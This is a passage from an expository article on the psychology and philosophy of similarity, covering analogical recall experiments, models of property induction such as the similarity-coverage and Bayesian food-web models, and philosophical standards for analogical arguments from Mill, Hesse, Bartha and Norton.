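| Raynal and colleagues, pizza makers | characters and setting | 18.5% | 81.5% |
| Trench and colleagues, first | objects and events | 96% | 53% |
| | objects only | 59% | 76% |
| Trench and colleagues, second | objects and events | 97% | 28% |
| | objects only | 72% | 71% |
| Minervino and Trench, films | a few objects and events | 52% | 14% |
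| Minervino and Trench, news | a few objects and events | 38.5% | 5.8% |

Surface matches that share both objects and events with the current case are always recalled more often than structural matches. Those that share only objects or characters may be recalled more often, less often or equally often. Whether surface similarity dominates memory therefore depends largely on whether events count as part of the surface. Gentner and colleagues included shared events in most of their surface matches, while Raynal and colleagues left them out almost completely.

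Two cases that share events may always share some structure as well. Trench and colleagues (2020) described their surface matches as sharing no structure with the target. *Accessing distant analogues over surface matches* (Trench, Tavernini and Minervino, 2025) reports the same pattern of results, but describes the matches as having partial structural similarities too weak to support useful inferences. The later description is more plausible, because an event usually suggests some of its typical causes and effects.

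The number of shared features also matters. Trench and colleagues matched the number of similar objects in each objects-only story to the number of relevant relations in the distant analogue. The stories with similar objects and events had that many of each, so they shared about twice as many separate elements with the target as the analogue did. These extra elements may explain some of their advantage, although the analogue also shared the causal links between its events with the target.

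The film and news experiments are the best evidence that surface similarity brings past cases to mind, because people had no list of stories to search and had often thought about the cases before. *Surface matches prevail over distant analogs during retrieval*, a 2024 journal article by Minervino and Trench, reports the same result with popular films and public events, and Minervino and colleagues found it again with films in 2025. However, each of the two 2022 experiments used only one target story. Earthquakes feature throughout *San Andreas*, so a target story with a weaker surface clue might have reminded more people of *Jurassic Park*.

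### Familiar categories

Gentner's 2025 encyclopedia article still lists the surface bias among the main findings of research on analogy. In the same year, Raynal and Sander proposed ADAPTER, a model intended to explain why some experiments find the bias and others don't. The name stands for "As Deep As Possible Target Encoding and Retrieval", according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Memory Chooses Meaning Over Surface Similarities*.

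In Raynal and Sander's model, which is based on about a hundred studies from the past fifty years, what people recall depends on how they understand the new situation, which in turn depends on the categories they already have. *Content or form?* (University of Geneva, 2025) gives the example of a friend who turns down a dinner invitation because of another appointment. Someone who sees this as an excuse may remember pretending to have a sore knee to get out of sports training, while someone who doesn't may remember the last dinner with that friend at the same restaurant.

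ADAPTER fits the tumour problem well. Most people have a category for excuses but none for weak forces that meet at one point, so they have no category in which to store the general's attack. ADAPTER also fits an odd result from a word-memory test, in which people who had seen the words "pipe" and "water" together sometimes later believed they had also seen "artery" and "blood". Raynal and colleagues take this as a sign that people store familiar relations without trying to.

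Other results are harder to explain with the model. Anja Jamrozik and Gentner used stories that belonged to familiar categories such as reciprocity, and people still mostly recalled surface matches unless the researchers named the category. The news experiment raises the same problem. An organisation that breaks its own rule is a clear case of hypocrisy, a category adults surely have, yet only 5.8% of people who read about the beaver hunters thought of the president's party.

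Raynal and Sander could answer that the story contained so much about beavers, wetlands and gardens that readers did not see it as a story about hypocrisy. The model allows for the way a situation is described. But if recalling a structural match is the only evidence that people used a category, the model can explain any result after the fact. Testing it requires a separate measure, such as asking people to sum up the new situation in a few words before asking what it reminds them of.

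More recent experiments give the idea some support. In *Retrieval of Analogous Events Belonging to the Same Schema-Governed Category*, people tended to recall events from the same category as the new one. Within that category, they favoured events that were similar to the new one on the category's most important dimensions. For excuses, one such dimension might be believability.

People's goals may also affect which cases they recall. In experiments by Trench and colleagues, people recalled fewer distant analogues when they had a strong surface match in memory than when they had a weak one (28% compared with 71% in the second experiment). Rivas and Trench found no such interference when people were trying to form a hypothesis, perhaps because this makes them think about the new situation for longer.

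### What experts and children notice

Experts have categories that beginners lack. In 1981 Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser found that beginners in physics tend to group problems by the objects in them, such as ramps or springs, while experts group them by the principle that solves them. Three simple problems, all without friction, show the difference:

- A block slides from rest down a ramp of height h. How fast is it moving at the bottom? Its energy is conserved, so mgh = ½mv².
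- A spring of stiffness k, compressed by a distance x, launches a block along a level floor. How fast does the block leave? Again energy is conserved, so ½kx² = ½mv².
- A block slides down a ramp at an angle θ. What is its acceleration? Newton's second law gives a = g sin θ.

Here m is the block's mass, v its speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. A beginner would probably group the two ramp problems together. An expert would group the first ramp problem with the spring problem, because replacing mgh with ½kx² turns the ramp solution into the spring solution.

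Laura Novick tested recall by giving mathematics students some worked problems and then a new one that looked like one of them but needed the method of another. The more expert students were more likely to think of the problem with the right method. Many of them still thought of the similar-looking problem first, but they rejected it sooner than the less expert students did, which explained part of their advantage.

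Knowledge can also affect how well people judge a match. Readers of the Karla stories ignored similar characters when they rated soundness, but the stories involved gifts and promises, which everyone understands. When Stephen Reed asked students how useful one mathematical problem would be for solving another, they relied heavily on surface similarity and sometimes preferred a problem that looked similar but needed a different solution.

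MAC/FAC can account for expertise without changing its two stages. Gentner and colleagues suggest that experts describe every problem in their field with the same small set of principles. If an expert's descriptions of the ramp and the spring both contain "energy is conserved", that term appears in both content vectors, so even the crude first stage will link the two problems.

Children show a similar change as they grow. When asked how a cloud is like a sponge, young children tend to say that both are round and fluffy, while older children and adults say that both hold water. Gentner calls this the relational shift. It affects how children use analogies as well as how they interpret them. Holyoak and Koh mention an experiment in which a seemingly minor surface difference between two problems made six-year-olds less able to use an analogy, even after being told to use it.

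General growth in memory and attention may explain part of the shift, but knowledge clearly contributes. Laura Kotovsky and Gentner found that children could match more abstract patterns after they learned to notice relations such as symmetry and a steady increase in size.

### Comparing cases and naming relations

Adults can learn to notice a shared structure in minutes if they compare two examples of it. Gick and Holyoak had some students read the story of the general and one about firefighters who put out a large blaze from several sides at once, then describe how the two were alike. These students were more likely to solve the tumour problem, both before and after a hint, than students who had compared one of these stories with an unrelated one. Richard Catrambone and Holyoak found that reading two analogous stories helped only when they required people to compare them.

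The usual explanation is that people who compare cases form a general description without the soldiers or fire, such as "weak forces from several directions add up at one point". A new problem then has to match only that description.

Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving inert knowledge*, found that people who compared two new examples of a principle became better at recalling older events that also fitted it. This is hard to explain if the only obstacle to recall is how people stored the older events, so how they describe the new situation must matter too, as both MAC/FAC and ADAPTER imply.

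The examples being compared must share a structure. Minervino, Valeria Olguín and Trench had people compare the tumour problem with Duncker's candle problem, where the task is to stop wax dripping on the floor. Both problems involve preventing damage, so the researchers hoped comparing them would help people think about the tumour problem more abstractly. Trench and colleagues report that the comparison produced neither a coherent general description nor better recall of distant analogues.

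Comparing examples helps young children too. Gentner and Laura Namy showed four-year-olds a picture of a fruit, called it a "blicket" and asked them to find another blicket. The children tended to choose something that looked similar, such as a balloon, over a different fruit, such as a banana. When they first saw two or four kinds of fruit called blickets, they tended to choose the fruit instead. The study tested how children understood a word rather than what they remembered, but it shows the same shift away from appearance.

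Naming a relation can have a similar effect. In another task, young children had to match objects in two sets by relative size, even though an object in one set looked just like an object of a different relative size in the other. They did better after learning to call the objects in each set "Daddy", "Mommy" and "Baby". Jamrozik and Gentner improved adults' recall of distant analogues by telling them that a story was an example of reciprocity. Writing out what a proverb means, unlike rating how clever it is, also helps people recall it when they later read another proverb with the same meaning.

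The invented counts for Karla's story show how a name could do this in MAC/FAC. Suppose a reader has noted "reciprocity" twice for Karla's story and twice for the story of the two countries, but not for the dying eagle. This adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the two countries' score, raising it from 12 to 16, while the eagle's stays at 15. Both stories now reach the second stage, where the engine compares the structure of each with that of Karla's story and scores the two countries higher.

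## Which kind of similarity guides generalisation to new cases

After recalling an earlier case, people must decide which of its properties the new case is likely to share. Lance Rips began the experimental study of such inferences in 1975 with *Inductive judgments about natural categories*. He asked people to imagine an island where every member of one species had caught a new contagious disease, and to estimate what proportion of another species would have it too. Heit (2000), in *Properties of inductive reasoning*, reports that people made stronger inferences from rabbits to dogs than from rabbits to bears, because rabbits and dogs seemed more alike. Inferences were also stronger from typical species, such as bluejays, than from less typical ones, such as geese. Rips proposed that people who know little about a property assume it follows the same pattern as properties they know better.

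### The similarity-coverage model

Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues (1990), in *Category-based induction*, proposed a formula for how strong people find an argument such as "Crows have this enzyme, so geese have it":

strength = α × similarity + (1 − α) × coverage

Similarity here means how much the animals in the conclusion resemble those in the premise. If there are several premises, only the closest one counts. Coverage is how well the premises represent the smallest familiar category that includes every animal in the argument, in this case birds. To calculate it, we take some examples of the category and average how similar each one is to its closest premise. The weight α lies between 0 and 1.

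Suppose someone thinks of five birds and sees these similarities between them (the numbers are invented):

| | Crow | Blackbird | Duck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Blackbird | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Duck | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Goose | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Sparrow | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The similarity of geese to crows is 0.2. The coverage that crows give is the average of the first column, which is 0.6. If α is 0.5, the argument from crows to geese has a strength of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4.

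If the conclusion is that all birds have the enzyme, both parts of the formula equal 0.6, and so does the strength. The model therefore implies that people will find "all birds have it" better supported than "geese have it", although geese are birds. People do make this mistake, which psychologists call the inclusion fallacy.

The model also explains why varied evidence is persuasive. Crows and ducks give a coverage of 0.88, while crows and blackbirds give only 0.64, because neither is much like a duck or a goose. Adding evidence can also weaken an argument. People found the inference from flies to bees stronger than the one from flies and orangutans to bees. Once orangutans are mentioned, the smallest category that includes all three is animals rather than insects, and flies and orangutans cover animals poorly.

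The model's formula does not include the property itself, so a researcher can collect similarity ratings in advance and use the same ratings whether the property is a gene, an infection or a habit. This was reasonable for the properties that Osherson and colleagues chose, such as needing biotin to make proteins, because most people have no beliefs about which animals need biotin. The evidence against a single kind of similarity therefore counts mainly against extending the model to properties that people know something about.

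### Anatomy and behaviour

Heit and Rubinstein (1994), in *Similarity and Property Effects in Inductive Reasoning*, tested whether one kind of similarity is enough to explain how people generalise properties. In two experiments, they told people that one kind of animal had a property and asked how likely another kind was to have it. Some properties were anatomical, such as having a liver with two chambers, and others were behavioural, such as preferring to feed at night. Some pairs of animals were alike in anatomy and others in behaviour.

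People made stronger inferences about the liver from chickens to hawks than from tigers to hawks, but the reverse was true for feeding at night. Similarly, they made stronger inferences about anatomy from whales to bears than from whales to tuna, but the reverse was true for travelling in a zigzag. No single set of similarity ratings can explain both answers about hawks, because hawks would have to be both more and less similar to chickens than to tigers. In the terms of the first section, hawks and tigers are functionally similar because both hunt, while chickens and hawks share a body plan inherited from other birds.

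In their third experiment, Heit and Rubinstein had people rate the animals' similarity separately for anatomy and for behaviour. Anatomical inferences depended only on anatomical similarity, but behavioural inferences depended on both kinds. This may be because an animal's body limits what it can do, so anatomy is some evidence about behaviour.

The effect also occurs with foods. Heit describes experiments by Brian Ross and Gregory Murphy with foods such as bagels, which are both a kind of bread and a breakfast food. People generalised a food's biochemical properties to other foods of the same type, but they generalised properties concerning how people use it to foods eaten on the same occasions. Four-year-olds make similar distinctions. When they learned what a pair of glass scissors was used for, they expected metal scissors to have the same use, but when they learned that the glass scissors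 would crack in very cold water, they expected this of a glass bottle instead.

Some inferences seem to go against similarity. People find "Poodles can bite through barbed wire, so German shepherds can" more convincing than the same argument from Dobermans, although Dobermans are much more like German shepherds. The obvious explanation is that if a weak dog can do it, a strong one can. Heit points out that the similarity-coverage model might account for this if people silently add a premise, such as that Rottweilers can bite through wire, because poodles and Rottweilers are more varied evidence than Dobermans and Rottweilers. But this works only if people think of a strong dog because the property requires strength.

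### Who eats whom

A disease can pass between a predator and its prey even if the two have little in common. In 2003 Patrick Shafto and John Coley compared how commercial fishermen and university students reason about marine creatures. The fishermen generalised diseases along the food web, more strongly from prey to predators than the reverse, but did not generalise other properties this way. The students did not adjust their reasoning to the property in this way.

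The students may not have known which creatures eat which. Shafto, Kemp and colleagues (2008), in *Inductive reasoning about causally transmitted properties*, tested this with food chains that almost everyone knows, such as carrots, rabbits and foxes. Fourteen people, mostly from a university, rated inferences from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). In one part of the study, they learned that one species carried a certain bacterium, and in the other that it had a certain enzyme for reproduction.

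| Inference | Bacterium | Enzyme |
|---|---|---|
| from food to the animal that eats it | 5.09 | 3.16 |
| from an animal to its food | 4.42 | 3.24 |
| two steps up the food chain | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| between close relatives, such as two mammals | 4.37 | 5.43 |
| between more distant relatives, such as a mammal and a bird | 4.11 | 3.68 |

For the bacterium, the direction of the food chain mattered, and biological relatedness made no reliable difference between the last two rows. For the enzyme, the reverse was true. The only unexpected result was that enzyme ratings also fell with distance along the food chain, but most of that drop disappeared in comparisons limited to equally related pairs.

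To reason like the fishermen, people therefore need to know both that eating can pass on an infection and what eats what. The students in 2003 probably knew only the first.

### One set of animals, two structures

Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum developed a way to model such differences with probabilities. Their account begins with every possible set of animals that might have the property. Before learning anything about a particular animal, a person considers some of these sets more likely than others. These starting probabilities are the prior. After learning that one animal has the property, the person rules out every set that does not contain it:

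P(second has it | first has it) = total prior of sets with both ÷ total prior of sets with the first

If some of a lion, a house cat and a zebra might have a property, there are eight possible sets of animals that have it, counting the empty set. If all eight were equally likely, learning that the lion has the property would leave the cat and the zebra each with a 50% chance of having it, the same as before, because two of the four sets that contain the lion also contain the cat, and two contain the zebra. This is another form of the ugly duckling result. To infer anything about the other animals from the lion, a person has to consider some sets more likely than others.

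In this account, the prior comes from a structure that connects the animals and a process that spreads the property through it. For genes, the structure is a family tree. Suppose the common ancestor of lions and house cats had a 50% chance of carrying a certain gene. The branches from that ancestor to the lion and to the cat are short, and the gene has a 10% chance of switching (appearing or disappearing) along each. The route from the same ancestor back to an older one and then down to the zebra is much longer, so let the chance of a switch there be 30%.

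The lion and the cat match if neither branch has a switch or if both do, and the same rule applies to the lion and the zebra:

P(cat | lion) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

P(zebra | lion) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%

For an infection, the structure is a food web, in which lions eat zebras and the house cat eats neither. Suppose each species has a 10% chance of catching the infection from some outside source, and an infected zebra population has a 50% chance of passing it on to lions. If zebras have it, the chance that lions have it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. These are the priors of the four sets that contain the lion:

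| Animals that have the property | Gene | Infection |
|---|---|---|
| lion only | 4.5% | 8.1% |
| lion and cat | 12.5% | 0.9% |
| lion and zebra | 4.5% | 4.95% |
| all three | 28.5% | 0.55% |
| total | 50% | 14.5% |

For the infection, the chance that the cat has it if the lion does is (0.9 + 0.55) ÷ 14.5 = 10%. For the zebra it is (4.95 + 0.55) ÷ 14.5, or about 38%. The cat is the better bet for the gene and the zebra for the infection, although the animals and the rule of inference are the same in both cases. The calculation also explains why people reason more confidently up the food chain. An infected zebra makes an infected lion 55% likely, but an infected lion makes an infected zebra only 38% likely, because the lion could have caught it elsewhere. (Shepard's account of how animals generalise from one good berry uses the same kind of calculation, with ranges of sizes in place of sets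 of animals.)

A food web doesn't show that a germ that can live in a lion may be well suited to a house cat. Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that ideas about susceptibility affect how some people reason about disease. Someone who knows this needs both the food web and a taxonomy of the species. In *An integrated account of generalization across objects and features*, Kemp, Shafto and Tenenbaum (2012) compared several ways to combine a structure that relates individuals or species with one that relates their features. In one of their examples, two cousins each have a 30% chance of being obese and about a 5% chance of having diabetes, which obesity can cause. Learning that the first cousin is obese raises his chance of diabetes to 16%, and raises the second cousin's chance of obesity to 48% and of diabetes to 8%. In three experiments, a model that merged both structures into one network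 of causes matched people's judgments better than models that combined only the predictions or the probabilities.

### Testing the structures

Shafto and colleagues tested the infection model more strictly with a food web that participants could not have known beforehand. Twenty people studied cards with statements about seven unnamed animals, such as "Animal A is eaten by animal D", and had to pass a quiz on them. They then answered 42 questions about how likely each animal was to share a disease with each of the others, and did the same for a second web. The model had only two adjustable numbers, the chance of catching the disease from outside and the chance of passing it on. With these set to 0.1 and 0.5, as in the lion example, its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.74 for one web and 0.92 for the other.

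In the last experiment, the animals had their real names and the cards also described how they were related. One group of 21 people judged diseases and another 21 judged genes. The researchers compared both sets of judgments with both models. Each cell gives the figure for a web of sea life and people first, then the figure for a web of land mammals.

| | Food-web model | Family-tree model |
|---|---|---|
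| Judgments about diseases | 0.84 and 0.81 | 0.27 and 0.12 |
| Judgments about genes | 0.33 and −0.10 | 0.91 and 0.90 |

This is strong evidence that people used different knowledge for the two properties. It is weaker evidence that they would do so unprompted, because the cards had just reminded them of both the food web and the family relationships. The first experiment is better evidence of unprompted use because it had no cards.

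The family tree in the last experiment also differed from the one biologists use. The cards grouped wolverines with squirrels and woodchucks as rodents, because people's similarity ratings put them there, but wolverines belong to the weasel family. People's inferences about genes follow the relationships they believe in, so someone can reason consistently from the tree and still be wrong about the animal.

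### Relevance theory

Douglas Medin and John Coley proposed a different explanation after interviewing a tree expert. When they asked which of two diseases was more likely to affect all trees, the expert chose the one that river birches get, because birches catch diseases easily and "if one gets it they all get it." On the next question, the expert chose the disease that ginkgos get, because ginkgos are so resistant that anything that infects them must be powerful. The expert worried that these answers contradicted each other, but they don't, because each relies on a different fact.

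Medin, Coley and colleagues (2003), in *A Relevance Theory of Induction*, argue that people assume a premise is there for a reason and look for what makes it informative. For example, if skunks have property X, it might be related to their stripes or their smell. People settle on stripes if the conclusion is about zebras, and on smell if it is about onions. A connection is more relevant the more it affects what people believe and the less effort it takes to find.

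The researchers tested eight predictions on 204 students in the United States, Australia and Belgium, but tested each prediction on only some of them. The students rated how strong or convincing each argument was on a scale from 1 to 9. Each average below covers several arguments of the same type as the example.

| Predicted to be stronger | Predicted to be weaker | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
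| gazelles, so lions | lions, so gazelles | 4.69 and 4.12 |
| bananas, so monkeys | mice, so monkeys | 4.69 and 4.50 |
| robins and iguanas, so goldfish | robins and worms, so goldfish | 4.10 and 3.89 |
| grain, so mice and hawks | grain, so hawks | 4.25 and 3.65 |
| humans, so oaks | humans and mosquitoes, so oaks | 3.79 and 4.19 |
| pigs and whales, so cobras | pigs and chickens, so cobras | 4.70 and 4.37 |
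| draft horses, so race horses and ponies | draft horses, so ponies | 6.55 and 5.83 |
| brown bears, so buffalo | brown, polar and grizzly bears, so buffalo | 5.17 and 4.63 |

Six of the predictions were correct. The difference between bananas and mice was too small to be reliable, and the prediction about mosquitoes failed because the extra premise made the argument stronger. Students' explanations partly support the theory. For arguments like the one from gazelles to lions, 70% mentioned the causal link, compared with 49% when the argument was reversed.

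The Bayesian account also predicts the result for gazelles and lions. But under any prior, the probability that grain shares a property with both mice and hawks can't exceed the probability that it shares the property with hawks, because every set that contains both also contains hawks. Medin and colleagues think mentioning mice helps people see how something in grain could reach a hawk. A defender of the Bayesian account could reply that the students rated how convincing the arguments were, not how probable their conclusions, and that an argument can be more convincing because it supplies a missing step.

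Medin and colleagues also object that a Bayesian model can't predict anything until researchers have measured people's beliefs about which animals share which features. If they measure those beliefs in nearly the same situation as the inference, the explanation starts to look circular. The food-web experiments largely avoid this problem because the cards fixed the structure in advance. Relevance theory has a similar weakness, since it offers no formula for weighing effort against effect. Medin and colleagues accept that both can seem vague.

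Heit challenged the evidence about premises whose animals share a distinctive feature, such as pigs and chickens, which are both farm animals. In another example, evidence from penguins and polar bears should be more varied than evidence from penguins and eagles, which are both birds, but people found it a less convincing basis for inferences about other animals. Medin and colleagues attributed this to the cold habitat that penguins and polar bears share. In their check of the materials, 20 research assistants had mostly judged the more closely related animals to be more similar.

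Heit had 45 people in Britain rate the similarity of such pairs from 1 to 9. On average, they gave penguins and polar bears 4.18 and penguins and eagles 3.18. The more closely related pair got the lower rating in all seven comparisons. Across 13 arguments, the more alike people found the two premises, the weaker a separate group found the argument (a correlation of −0.86). This looks like the usual preference for varied evidence, which the similarity-coverage model already explains. The challenge does not affect the results that depend on causes or on adding a second conclusion.

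It also makes overall similarity harder to define. Heit's explanation works only if a shared habitat can outweigh the difference between a bird and a mammal when people judge how alike two animals are. If so, people may already be looking for a relevant feature when they judge similarity.

### Does "similarity" still explain anything?

If we know the family tree and the chance of a mutation, we can calculate how likely a cat is to share a lion's gene without mentioning similarity. Saying that cats and lions are "similar with respect to genes" then only repeats that they are close in the tree. This supports Goodman's view that the word "similar" is a blank to be filled.

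Similarity has even more trouble explaining inferences about disease in a food web, because a lion and a zebra don't need to be alike for one to infect the other. These inferences depend on a causal connection between the animals, not on causal similarity. They also differ strongly depending on whether they go from predator to prey or from prey to predator, while ratings of the animals' similarity do not.

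Shafto and colleagues also imagine a scientist who has recorded a thousand diseases on an island. The scientist could predict the next one well from the records alone, by noting which species tend to fall ill together. But suppose people on the island start eating kelp, and mako sharks stop eating tuna. Someone who understands how the diseases spread can work out the new pattern immediately, while someone who has only the records, or only a table of similarities, would have to start collecting data again.

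One argument for similarity is that it provides evidence for the structures themselves. In the experiment with named animals, the researchers built the family tree from similarity ratings by a separate group of people, so similarity was not redundant for judgments about genes. They also report that the similarity-coverage model fitted those judgments about as well as the tree did. Heit and Rubinstein's separate ratings of anatomy and behaviour also predicted inferences that the raters had not been asked to make.

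A defender can also include the structures in the definition of similarity. Heit's *Features of Similarity and Category-Based Induction* applies Tversky's contrast model to property induction, including the effects of different properties and contexts. In the lion example, a measure of weighted shared features can reproduce the earlier probabilities, including the difference between the two directions. Each possible set of infected animals is treated as a feature, with its prior as the weight. The features that lions and zebras share have a total weight of 5.5, compared with 14.5 for all the lion's features and 10 for all the zebra's. Dividing 5.5 by the lion's total gives 38%, and dividing it by the zebra's gives 55%.

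But these weights come from the food web, so someone who did not know what lions eat could not have found them by comparing a lion with a zebra. For infections, then, calling two animals similar only restates the explanation. Kemp and colleagues think that in most real problems people know only some of the relevant causes. In those cases, similarity is also a clue to the unknown causes, as it was for the smoker's identical twin.

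Neither side has explained how people decide which structure or respect to use. In the food-web experiments, the researchers assigned the family tree to genes and the food web to diseases. People who hear about an unfamiliar property have to choose for themselves, and Shafto and colleagues leave it to future models to explain how they do this.

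## When similarity justifies an analogical argument

People who have to choose which similarities to rely on can choose badly. Philosophers have therefore asked when an argument from similarity is a good one. In its plainest form, the argument goes:

- The base has properties P and Q.
- The target has property P.
- So the target has property Q.

In 1610 Galileo used an argument like this about the moon. Through his telescope, he saw points of light appear on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. Mountain tops on Earth catch the sun before the plains do, so he concluded, correctly, that the moon has mountains. But the moon also has large depressions that look like seas, and an argument of the same form leads to the false conclusion that they contain water. We therefore can't tell from the form of the argument which conclusion to believe. The philosopher John Norton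 gives both examples in *The Material Theory of Induction*.

### Why counting isn't enough

John Stuart Mill thought we could judge whether similarity justifies an analogical argument by the proportion of properties two things share. If they agree in nine of ten known properties, he argued, there is a 90% chance that they agree in another, provided we already know a lot about both.

The percentage of properties that two things share depends on which properties someone lists. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that there might be life on other planets because they resemble Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) lists four similarities between Earth and Mars: both orbit the sun, have at least one moon, spin on an axis and are subject to gravity. If a supporter of Reid adds one difference, that Mars has no oceans, the planets share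 four of five properties, or 80%. A critic who also lists Mars's thin air, cold and lack of a global magnetic field gets four of eight, or 50%, from an equally accurate list.

Shared structure, like shared appearance, can also be irrelevant to the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein compared swans of the same colour with line segments of the same length. "Has the same colour as" and "has the same length as" follow the same logical rules. For example, if a matches b and b matches c, then a matches c. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

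Similarity can make a conclusion certain if we know that some properties determine the one we want to infer:

Q = F(P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ)

If a used car's age, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history determine what it is worth to a buyer, two cars that are alike in all six are worth the same to that buyer. If we know the value of the first car, we can infer the value of the second without knowing the formula that relates these properties to value. Researchers who test a drug on animals can seldom argue this way because they don't know every property that affects how the drug works, so they need a standard for weaker arguments.

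### Hesse on sound and light

Mary Hesse proposed a standard in 1966 for when similarity justifies an analogical argument. She arranged an analogy in two columns, one for the base and one for the target. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the columns. Vertical relations connect properties within a column, and Hesse thought they should be causal.

One of her examples compares sound with light. Gentner describes two of the pairs, loudness with brightness and pitch with colour. This table adds others and shows roughly what physicists knew in the middle of the nineteenth century:

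| Sound | Light | Analogy |
|---|---|---|
| echoes | reflections | positive |
| loudness | brightness | positive |
| pitch | colour | positive |
| two sounds can cancel | two beams can cancel | positive |
| can't cross a vacuum | crosses a vacuum | negative |
| needs a medium, such as air | unknown | neutral |

The positive analogy consists of the properties we know the base and target share, and the negative analogy consists of the properties in which we know they differ. The neutral analogy consists of properties of the base that the target may or may not have, so new conclusions come from these properties.

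The first four rows belong together because sound is a wave. Larger vibrations make it louder, and faster ones make it higher in pitch. Two sounds cancel where the peaks of one wave meet the troughs of the other. Middle C has a wavelength of about 1.3 metres (340 metres a second divided by 262 vibrations a second), so two loudspeakers playing it in step tend to cancel at a spot 65 centimetres further from one than from the other. If light is also a wave, two beams should cancel in some places and leave them dark. Thomas Young observed this as dark bars in the early nineteenth century.

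The same comparison suggested that light needs a medium. A sound wave consists of moving air, so sound can't cross a vacuum. Science-Education-Research's *Light travels as impulses between particles in the ether* quotes a biography of Christiaan Huygens, who tried in the seventeenth century to explain light as impulses passing between fine particles of an "ether". He couldn't make the comparison with sound fit the mathematics. Light also crosses a vacuum, which could have counted against the idea that it needs a medium. But *‘Transported Shiver of Bodies'*, an essay on the Victorian ether, explains that a medium seemed necessary once light appeared to be a wave. The ether therefore had to fill even a vacuum.

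This led to a testable prediction. Someone who moves through the air towards a sound meets it faster than someone standing still. The Earth moves round the sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so light travelling through the ether should take longer to make a round trip along the Earth's direction of motion than one of the same length across it. The expected difference was about five parts in a billion. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for it with an instrument sensitive enough to detect it, and found nothing of the expected size. Einstein's theory of relativity later did without the ether.

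Hesse set three conditions for an acceptable analogical argument. The base and target must share observable properties, the vertical relations must be causal, and the target must not be known to lack the essential properties or causes of the base. Before 1887, the argument for the ether arguably met all three. The ether's nonexistence doesn't refute Hesse, because an acceptable analogical argument can still have a false conclusion. Norton points out that a general warning against weak analogies would hardly have helped the physicists, since this one looked strong until they had more facts.

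Hesse's conditions are also too strict in some cases. Mathematical analogies, for example, don't involve causes. Hesse also thought that the comparison between heat and a fluid became unacceptable once physicists discovered that heat isn't conserved. But whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion. This one rules out the inference that the total amount of heat stays the same. We can still infer that a larger temperature difference makes heat flow faster, because this doesn't require heat to be a substance.

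### Bartha's two requirements

The philosopher Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia article, starts with the conclusion and works back to the properties that matter for it. Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, restates his two requirements:

- Prior association: there is a clear link between P and Q in the base. It can be causal, but it can also be a proof, an explanation or a statistical correlation.
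- Potential for generalisation: there is no compelling reason to think that the same link can't hold in the target.

To apply them, we list the critical factors, which are the features of the base that the link depends on. The target must have at least one of these factors, and we must not know that it lacks any of the others. We ignore all other similarities and differences.

Bartha gives a mathematical example. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. If one side is x and two adjacent sides add up to c, the area is x(c − x), which is greatest when x = c/2. With c = 6, for instance, a 3 by 3 square has an area of 9 and a 2 by 4 rectangle has an area of 8. The proof uses formulas for perimeter and area and a method for finding the largest value. Boxes have counterparts of all these, so it is plausible that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes whose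 edges have the same total length. This is true, and if the length, width and height add up to 9, for example, a cube has a volume of 27 and a 2 by 3 by 4 box has a volume of 24.

Bartha also explains why a difference can strengthen an argument, as the lack of a preventive cause did in Lee and Holyoak's research. For example, microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and therefore less like Antarctica, but the argument for life on Mars is stronger for that period because cold hinders life.

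An argument that meets both requirements shows only that its conclusion is worth investigating, which Bartha distinguishes from showing that it is probable. By this standard, it was reasonable for physicists in 1850 to look for the ether.

### Norton's rejection of general rules

Norton thinks philosophers should stop looking for a general test of when an analogical argument is justified. Mill's version accepts too many bad arguments. Hesse added causal links, but her version needs a theory of what causes are. Bartha added other kinds of link, each with its own conditions, and someone still has to judge how to balance them. Norton expects every new version to leave gaps because, in his view, inferences are justified by facts about the particular subject, and those facts differ from case to case.

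Galileo's argument depends on the fact that straight rays of sunlight produce the shadows on both the Earth and the moon. Once we accept this, we hardly need the comparison with the Earth. Norton says that Galileo could equally have used a person's head turning in a room lit by a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up first.

The same fact gives the height of the mountains. Some peaks lit up when they were a twentieth of the moon's diameter from the edge of the sunlight. A ray that just grazes the surface at that edge continues in a straight line to the peak. The ray, the moon's radius and the line from its centre to the peak form a right-angled triangle:

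height = √(R² + d²) − R

Galileo took the moon's radius, R, to be 1,000 miles, so the distance d was 100 miles. The formula gives a height of just under 5 miles, and Galileo concluded that the highest mountains were over 4 miles tall. The inference that the moon had water had no comparable support, because sunlight casts the same shadows in a dry basin as in one with a sea at the bottom.

Norton also argues that scientists test analogies by measurement. In the 1930s, physicists compared an atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds a drop together, and they supposed that something similar holds a nucleus together against the electrical repulsion of its protons. Their calculations imply that a nucleus with Z protons, and A protons and neutrons combined, is stable against splitting only when Z²/A is less than about 42.2. For uranium-238, Z²/A is about 35.6, close enough to the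 limit to help explain why uranium is prone to split. But the comparison predicted the energy levels of nuclei badly. The physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed similarities and differences between drops and nuclei, but they judged the comparison by its predictions, not by weighing one list against the other.

Bartha agrees that no universal rule exists and that Norton is right about Galileo. But he objects that people often use an analogy before they know any fact that connects the two cases. For example, they can see that the result about squares might extend to cubes before they have a theorem about shapes in any number of dimensions, and the analogy helps them find that theorem.

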